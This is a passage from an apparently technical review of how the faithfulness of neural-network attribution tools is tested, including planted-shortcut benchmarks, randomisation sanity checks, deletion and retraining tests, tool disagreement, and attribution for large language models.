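Suppose the review is "a slow #1 but touching #0 film", and a tool ranks its words #1, touching, slow, #0, then the rest. One of the top two words is a marker, so the precision is 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far down the ranking you have to go to find both markers, which is four places here. In a review of 20 words plus two markers, a random ranking has an expected precision of 0.09.

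They repeated the experiment with three data sets, three kinds of shortcut and two kinds of network. The networks were BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and the LSTM, an older design that processes a text word by word. The table gives the precision for two of the nine combinations of data and shortcut. In the second combination, the reviews were about ten times longer, and #0 or #1 set the label only if a third marker was also present.

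| Tool | BERT, short reviews, order of markers | BERT, long reviews, third marker | LSTM, short reviews, order of markers | LSTM, long reviews, third marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of placeholder words | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
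| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The plain gradient did best on BERT, with precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations, and did much worse on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradient less noisy, which would fit the calculations of Balduzzi and colleagues. LIME was never far from the best tool in these four columns. The comparison didn't include SHAP.

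Small settings mattered as much as the choice of tool. A text network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives each word a list of slopes, which the software must combine into one score. Using the list's length (the square root of the sum of squares) gave the results in the table. Averaging the slopes gave BERT precisions between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative slopes cancel. A word with slopes of 3 and −3 has a length of 4.2 but an average of 0. Some researchers had rejected the length because it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Integrated Gradients was just as sensitive to its baseline. For BERT, a baseline of zeros gave the same precision as gradient × input, so averaging over the path did not improve precision.

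A tool that finds a simple shortcut can miss a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input found a single planted word every time on all three data sets, but its precision on the long reviews dropped to 0.35 when the label depended on two words.

These figures all come from a single training run per network, so small differences between tools may be chance. The check in step 4 establishes that the network responds to the order of the markers, but not how much it relies on each one. As Bastings and colleagues note, the first marker reveals the label, so a network might react strongly to that marker and only weakly to the other. A faithful tool would then rank one marker high and the other lower, and would receive only half the possible score. This may explain part of the gradient's score of 0.51 on the LSTM, though gradient × input put both markers near the top for the same network.

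Invented words are also easier to notice than most natural shortcuts. Studies cited by Bastings and colleagues found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT networks trained on such reviews largely ignore the rest of the text. That shortcut consists of four words close together in a fixed order. Other shortcuts depend on grammar, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. They therefore tested only shortcuts made of particular words, where highlighting is most likely to help.

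### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

The first experiments used images. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built pairs of networks so that a given feature should matter more to one network than to the other, and found that some tools were more likely than others to highlight features that didn't matter. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 tools on several faults that a developer might want to catch.

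For the shortcut test, researchers cut birds and dogs out of photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. An eight-layer network learned to tell the two apart. To check that it used the backgrounds, the researchers gave it backgrounds with no animal, and it sorted 97% into the expected class.

They then used the structural similarity index to compare each tool's map with two answer keys. The index measures how alike two images look, from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The first key credits only the background, not the animal. The second is the first key multiplied by the tool's own map of the empty background.

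| Tool | Similarity to first key | Similarity to second key |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad (how much the gradient varies over noisy copies) | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools identified the background. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the second column, because a tool scores well there if it treats the background the same way with and without an animal, even if its map is wrong. VarGrad ranked first of the 15 tools under one key and second to last under the other.

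The similarity index may itself be unreliable. In another test, the researchers made gradient maps for pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on clothes and one on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. The maps looked alike because both showed the outline of the garment.

The tools did worse at detecting wrong labels. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared the maps for the same image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with its wrong label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the tools, so a developer could hardly use them to spot a mislabelled image.

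The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells networks for recognising dog breeds. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the company should sell the network. For a sound network, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Participants rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

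### Labels decided by a coin

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that the right answer in the bird and dog test wasn't known after all. They found that a network trained on those images can be highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. Such a network has learned two ways to get the answer, so a map that highlights the dog may be correct. Also, cutting the dog out of an image leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background still reveals that there was a dog.

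They solve this by making everything else in the image useless for predicting the label. They took pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and replaced each photograph's label with the result of a coin flip. No feature of the bird can predict such a label, so no network can expect to get more than 50% right on the unaltered photographs. They then altered every photograph with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, or a stripe of random pixels. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the alteration, since the chance of doing so by luck is below one in $10^{40}$.

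They trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type, a design with 34 layers, and used the 70 or so that passed 95%. For each map they computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the region that the alteration can affect. In a correct map, the share is close to 1. A random map gives the region whatever share of the image it covers.

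SHAP did best out of five tools, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the credit on average, compared with 40% for a random map, but almost a third of the credit still went to pixels that could not have helped. This measure is strict because tiny scores on thousands of irrelevant pixels add up, and those scores may matter less to a user who looks only at the brightest patch. SHAP's success varied a lot with the kind of alteration. It worked well for watermarks, particularly large ones, but users need the most help with marks that are hard to see.

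The tools also had more trouble with photographs that had no watermark. The missing watermark gave the network good reason to call such a photograph negative, so the correct map would highlight the empty place where a watermark could have been. LIME works by hiding parts of a photograph, so it can't test the effect of adding a watermark. A map for a negative prediction can therefore mislead a user about the reason for it.

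Zhou and colleagues also tried labels that were only partly random, so that the bird and the alteration both carried information. Suppose a network gets 100% right with the alteration, 80% from the bird alone, and 50% with neither. By Shapley's rule, the alteration adds 50 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 35. The bird adds 30 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, an average of 15. The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit, though its share can fall as the bird becomes more informative. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley's rule, but its maps showed this decline clearly only for watermarks, not for the other alterations. This mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the 69% result, because the calculation here divides up a network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up a single prediction.

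The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, yet they received an average of only 10.3% of the attention weight over 11 training runs. Someone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have missed the only words that could predict the label. Other networks first select a few words, then classify the review from those words alone. Nearly all of these selected articles almost perfectly, but when the researchers added other articles that had no connection with the label, the networks often selected some of them too.

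### Computer-generated scenes and birds

Altered photographs still contain details that the experimenter didn't choose, so some researchers generate the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes of simple objects with questions about them. The software that draws each scene also records which pixels belong to each object. For a question about the colour of a particular cube, the experimenter can therefore check whether a map highlights that cube. The paper compares ten tools and reports that some of the results contradict earlier comparisons. The test relies on the assumption that a network that answers correctly used the object in question. This is reasonable for a varied set of questions, but it makes the right answer less certain than in the coin-flip design.

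*FunnyBirds* (2023) is a data set of 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and the species are designed so that removing a part never turns one into another. An experimenter can generate the same bird without its beak, run the network again, and compare the change in output with the score that a tool gave the beak. The right answer comes from the network's own behaviour, so it doesn't depend on which parts the experimenter expected the network to use. The test also scores parts that people can name, which is closer to what a user wants to know than the single-pixel changes that Bilodeau and colleagues tested. Real photographs rarely allow this test, because removing the beak from a photographed bird leaves a hole or a smudge.

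### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the experiments so far, the person judging the map knew what had been planted, but a developer who receives a finished network usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to sort children into five stages of bone development. The researchers added one of three signals to every image of the pre-puberty stage: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

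To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to stages other than pre-puberty. They added the signal and counted how many images switched to pre-puberty. If more than 85% switched, they classed the network as relying on the shortcut. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class, they classed it as normal. They then gave tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each map resembled one that highlights only the tag.

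| Tool | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The tools highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it, so the results in the first and third columns, where Guided Backpropagation looks best, are less encouraging than they appear. For dogs, the gradient map pointed to the tag slightly more clearly when the network didn't rely on it. A normal network may still react a little to a tag without changing its prediction, and a map could correctly show that reaction. But users need to distinguish a slight reaction from complete reliance, and these maps hardly help them do so.

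Next, the researchers tested images without a tag, which may be all that a developer has. For hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.75, while the other three tools gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, and someone with a clean network for comparison might notice, but a developer with only one network could not make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task.

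None of the influence tools revealed the network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew the blur was there. An influence map can highlight the background, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on how sharp the background is.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated on the same five-point scale whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds. Those who saw only the predictions gave the network with the shortcut a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, such as "tag", instead of maps.

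Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users who already suspect a visible shortcut compute maps for images that contain it and for the class it might indicate. The tools did best in this case, but these users need them least because they can also test the network directly, by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many predictions switch. That test would not raise the false alarms in the table.

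### Which tool is best, and for which network

Different experiments have favored different methods. Integrated Gradients and VarGrad each came first under one answer key in 2020. SHAP did best on the altered bird photographs, and the plain gradient did best on BERT. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding known tags but also the most prone to false alarms. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-shortcut design of Adebayo and colleagues and found that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients beat the original. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey noted that even evaluations on the same benchmarks differ on which tool is the most faithful.

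The networks in these experiments are also small and old. Bastings and colleagues warn that results may differ for networks of another size or depth, and their comparison of BERT with the LSTM shows how much the design alone can change the ranking of the tools. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that on ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, a new variant of LRP located objects better than all the tools it was compared with, including some made for transformers. This doesn't settle which tool is the most faithful, because the network could have recognised the object partly from its surroundings, and a map that stays on the object would then be wrong. Faithfulness matters more now that developers use influence scores to correct networks as well as to inspect them, because a flaw in the scores can carry over into the corrected network, as *Playing the Network Backward* points out.

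Without a ranking of tools that holds across networks, Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their chosen tool before using it to explain the real network. The developer trains a similar network on data with a planted feature and checks that the tool finds it. A tool that fails this test is not worth using on the real network. Passing is weaker evidence, because a tool that finds a planted watermark may still miss a blur or a pattern of several words. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that such evaluations in general might not transfer to real-world cases.

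## Tests without a known right answer

Tests that use planted features require a specially trained network. Other tests can be run on the network a developer wants to explain, and check for properties that correct scores should have. For example, the scores should change when the network changes, and hiding the top-ranked features should change the prediction.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

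A network's weights contain everything it learned in training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant to explain the network should change if someone destroys those weights. They ran this test:

1. Make a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
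3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, a large image network whose weights were randomised in 17 stages, and small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. A second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

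The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The researchers attributed the resemblance to the convolutional design. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's slope depends on which of the ReLU units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but differs at an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the weights are.

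Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results because both multiply a slope by the input. For an image of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, a network with random weights might produce slopes of 0.5, −1, 0.7 and −0.4, which give products of 0, 0, 0.63 and −0.4. Another random network might produce slopes of −0.8, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, which give products of 0, 0, −0.54 and 0.9. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, but with opposite signs. For Inception, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and their rankings of the pixels stayed similar when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

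### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network uses the digit, and an untrained one may also respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, so a tool that produced them would fail the test.

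They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one wouldn't single out. In one task, the image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for the random network. The evidence consists mainly of example maps and covers only two tools, but it does show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned. A developer with ordinary photographs still can't tell whether an unchanged map is correct or merely traces edges.

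Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more basic problem: random noise passes the test. The structural similarity index, one of the measures used in 2018, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a "tool" ignores the network and draws new random numbers each time, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.0009$, a usual setting for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the factor is then about 0.009, which counts as an almost perfect result. A tool can therefore improve its score by being noisier, and plain gradients of deep networks are very noisy.

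They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. The lake did stay dark in LRP maps for the VGG-16 image network when the researchers randomised everything above layer 12. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, randomising the weights of a single layer often left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar in those cases.

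Binder has an interest in faulting the randomisation test, because he helped to invent LRP, which does poorly on it, but anyone can check the argument about noise. The argument about intact lower layers explains why a good map might change little when only the upper layers have been randomised, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little even when the whole network was. Defending those maps requires Yona and Greenfeld's argument that even a random network responds to the object.

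Later versions of the test change what it compares. The simplest fix is to keep the signs, and Binder and colleagues cite work in which Integrated Gradients passes once the comparison includes them. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes a tool uses to send relevance back through the network, rather than the finished maps. This measure distinguishes trained from randomised networks even where the maps look alike. It can show that a tool's calculation depends on the weights, but that doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

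Researchers also still run the original version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new image network, finds low similarity between the maps before and after, and takes this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because maps of random noise would also have had low similarity.

### Deletion and insertion

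A deletion test checks the ranking of features against the network's own output. The experimenter removes the top-ranked feature, then the next one as well, and so on, running the network each time. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

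Suppose a network reads the review "awful, not good" and gives these scores for how negative it is.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| awful, not, good | 0.9 |
| not, good | 0.8 |
| awful, not | 0.6 |
| awful, good | 0.3 |
| awful | 0.5 |
| not | 0.1 |
| good, or no words | 0 |

Tool A ranks the words in the order "awful", "not", "good", while Tool B ranks them "not", "awful", "good". To get a single number for each test, the experimenter plots the scores against the share of words removed or restored, joins the points with straight lines, and measures the area under the resulting line.

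| Test | Tool A's scores | Area | Tool B's scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.42 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.52 | 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.38 |

Tool B does better on the deletion test, and tool A does better on the insertion test. Removing "not" changes the prediction most, because "good" then counts in the review's favour, but on its own "not" has little effect and "awful" has a large one. The two tests measure a word's effect alongside different sets of other words, so when words interact, no single ranking has to be best on both.

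Deleting parts of an image creates a further problem, because a photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, not because the squares hide evidence. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to Hooker and colleagues. It also cites Wang and Wang, who optimized the test score directly by searching for the removal order that changes the prediction most. Such an order can score higher than any explanation without reflecting how the network handles real images. Binder and colleagues fill the gaps with a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the altered images closer to real ones, though they are still artificial.

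### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter scores the pixels in every image in the data set, removes the top-ranked ones, and trains a new network on the altered images. Images with missing pixels are then no longer unlike the network's training data. If its accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones lack. Cai and colleagues recount that many popular tools did no better than removing pixels at random.

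A correct explanation can fail ROAR because retraining changes what the test measures. A deletion test measures which features the original network relies on, while ROAR measures which features any network would need. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and savings carry the same information. A correct explanation gives all the credit to income. After the experimenter removes income, the retrained model learns from savings and is just as accurate, so ROAR would rate the correct explanation as worthless.

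Cai and colleagues identify another cause of the poor results. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image, and these often belong to the object. For example, a patch of fur might add 0.5 to the network's raw score for "dog" and 1.5 to its raw score for "wolf". If these are the only two classes and their scores were equal before, the probability of "dog" falls from 50% to 27%. The patch therefore gets a negative score for "dog", even though it is evidence of a dog. After the positive pixels are removed, a retrained network can still recognise the dog from the negative ones.

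After ROAR removed 90% of the pixels in a photograph of a kite according to their Integrated Gradients scores, the kite's outline was still visible. Removing pixels by the absolute size of their scores instead brought accuracy to 6% below that of random removal. Changing the removal rule was therefore enough to make Integrated Gradients pass a test it had appeared to fail.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. An explanation then scores well if its selected features are enough for the task, and it isn't penalised for ignoring a duplicate such as savings. They also propose retraining only the last layer of the original network, which ties the result more closely to the network under study. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. One source of error remains in all these versions,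 because the outline of the blanked-out area can itself reveal the object, as the dog-shaped hole did in the pasted photographs of birds and dogs.

### Stability

Users expect two nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical scores. One way to measure this is to search the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the altered copy $z$ that moves the scores $\phi$ the most:

$$\max_{z \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(z)\rVert}{\lVert x - z\rVert}.$$

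Deep networks can do very badly on such tests. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which attackers produced almost any explanation map they wanted while barely changing the prediction. This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on a map as evidence, because whoever supplies the image can influence the map.

An unstable score isn't necessarily wrong, though. Take the loan score 1 + max(0, income − 3 × debt) and an applicant with an income of 6. At a debt of 1.99, she scores 1.03, and the gradient is 1 for income and −3 for debt. At a debt of 2.01, she scores 1, and the gradient is zero for both. The gradient changes sharply while the prediction barely changes, but the gradient is correct in both cases, because a small increase in income would raise her score at the first debt and not at the second. Integrated Gradients, with the baseline applicant's income of 4 and debt of 2,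 is much steadier, since its score for income falls only from 0.03 to 0, but it doesn't show that she is close to a threshold.

Dombrowski and colleagues make gradients harder to manipulate by replacing each ReLU with Softplus, a smooth curve that rounds off the corner where ReLU's slope jumps. But the resulting scores describe a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

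The same ambiguity arises when a developer retrains the model and the scores change, as they did for the electrocardiogram networks. The tool may be unreliable, or the new network may use different features. To find out which, the developer has to change features in both networks and compare the effects.

Stability tests and randomisation tests catch opposite faults. Random noise passes a randomisation test and fails a stability test, while a map that never changes does the reverse. Passing both does not prove that an explanation is faithful. A tool that multiplied each pixel's brightness by an arbitrary number derived from the weights could pass both without explaining the model's predictions.

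### Disagreement between tools

People who use these tools at work often run several and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different tools couldn't be compared, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

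The researchers based six measures on these habits. Suppose one tool's top three features for an applicant are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are income (+), age (−) and debt (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
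| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four data sets: COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each), AG News (127,600 sentences sorted by topic) and photographs of everyday objects. The tools disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and more on text than on tabular data.

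For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. On the news sentences, they compared the top 11 words, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of tools. Rank agreement is a strict measure, because moving one word to the top of a list can shift all the others out of place. But even ignoring order, the gradient and gradient × input, which agreed comparatively well, shared only 61% of their top words.

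For photographs, the result depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole outlined regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. Disagreement appeared even for logistic regression, which is a linear formula followed by a fixed curve. In the bank's linear score, for example, the gradient ranks debt first (−0.8 against 0.5), while gradient × input ranks the applicant's income first (3.0 against −0.8). Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The results on tables fit this explanation, because the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, the two tools in each pair give the same scores.

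In a second study, few participants chose between tools by asking which one suited the question. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a tool's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% either used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, is based on twelve of these 14 people.

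*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. Integrated Gradients and Shapley's rule agreed with each other on the product and the sum of two features, but both gave the product the same scores as the sum, which hid the difference between them. Comparing the tools' scores with measured effects, as researchers have done inside language models, is more informative than comparing the tools with each other.

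### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

Another common test measures how much a map overlaps a region a person has marked, such as a radiologist's outline of a disease. The usual measure divides the area the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together.

Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs could learn to look for the drain. Suppose a radiologist outlines 2,000 pixels of collapsed lung. Tool A marks 2,000 pixels, of which 1,600 lie inside the outline. Its score is the overlap divided by the total area covered by the marks and the outline, or 1,600/2,400 = 0.67. Tool B marks the drain, which is outside the outline, and scores zero. If the network does rely on the drain, tool B is faithful, and tool A would falsely reassure a doctor about a network that would miss untreated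 patients.

The outline marks where the radiologist sees disease, so the overlap measures how plausible the map is. It measures faithfulness only if the network uses the same evidence as the radiologist, which is often what the developer wanted to find out. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because either the tool or the network could be at fault. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that even an edge detector can highlight the parts of an image that seem relevant to the prediction, and that a person who expects an explanation may then read one into its output.

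Overlap with an outline is still useful if the aim is to locate disease. A hospital could use it to decide whether a map points doctors to the right place, however the network reached its prediction.

### Tests that rank the tools in different orders

If all these tests measured faithfulness, they should broadly agree on which tools are best, but Binder and colleagues found that two of them ranked the tools differently. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The other test replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, in the order of each tool's scores. On that test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat those three.

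Both results can be true of the same map. Guided Backpropagation tends to mark the outlines of objects, and blurring an object usually lowers the network's confidence, even if the map reflects nothing specific to that network. The gradient changes with every change in the weights, but its noise scatters the highest scores over the image, so blurring the highest-scoring pixels first may hide the object only slowly.

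More recent work hasn't produced a common ranking. Cai and colleagues observe that the best tool and settings vary with the kind of input, the network's design and the number of features. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that its comparison of routes and the usual comparison of maps detect different aspects of a tool's sensitivity to the weights. There are now so many measures that users are unsure how to proceed, so *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares the measures themselves on tabular data.

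A developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing a test that matches the intended use. A deletion test suits someone who wants to know which words to cut from a text to change its classification, because the test itself cuts words. But finding out whether a medical network uses the lung or the drain requires a test that changes the lung or the drain. A high score on a test that covers parts of the image with grey squares is a poor substitute.

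## Experiments on large language models

The networks in the earlier experiments returned a few numbers, such as a score for "dog" or for a negative review. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then one is picked and added to the text. The input can run to thousands of tokens, so there are far more features to score. An explanation tool can't divide the output text among those features the way it divides a number. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Much of a sentence's meaning also comes from combinations of words, which single-word scores describe badly.

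### Turning an answer into a number

Most tools keep the model's original answer and calculate how probable it would be if part of the input were missing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for answers that draw on documents the user supplies. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If deleting a sentence from the document lowers this to 0.09, the answer is only a quarter as likely, so the sentence mattered. A linear formula fitted to the probabilities themselves could predict values below 0 or above 1, so *ContextCite* converts each probability $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which here falls from −0.58 to −2.31.

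This number applies only to one exact wording. If deleting the sentence makes the model write "22 April" instead of "April 22", the original wording becomes less probable although the meaning hasn't changed. The number also doesn't show what the model would write instead, so anyone who wants to know whether the answer would change still has to rerun the model and read its new answer.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) has the model write a new answer for each altered input. A second network turns the original and new answers into lists of numbers, and the method explains how similar those lists are. Paraphrases therefore count as nearly the same answer, but two sentences that differ only in the name of a disease may also be scored as similar. Each new answer also adds randomness.

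### "Never fails to impress"

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what single-word scores miss. Replacing "never" with a placeholder switches the model's prediction from positive to negative. Tools such as SHAP and LIME assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, although neither is a word of praise.

Suppose a sentiment model gives the sentence these scores, where a higher score means more praise.

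| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 1 |
| Only "never" | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −3 |
| Both | 5 |

On its own, "never" lowers the score by 2 and "fails" lowers it by 4. Together they raise it by 4, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley's rule adds half of that 10 to each word's separate effect, so "never" gets 3 and "fails" gets 1. Someone who saw only these scores would think "fails" was a mildly positive word.

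SPEX also gives scores to combinations. It uses a formula in which $u$ is 1 for a word that stays and −1 for a word that the mask hides:

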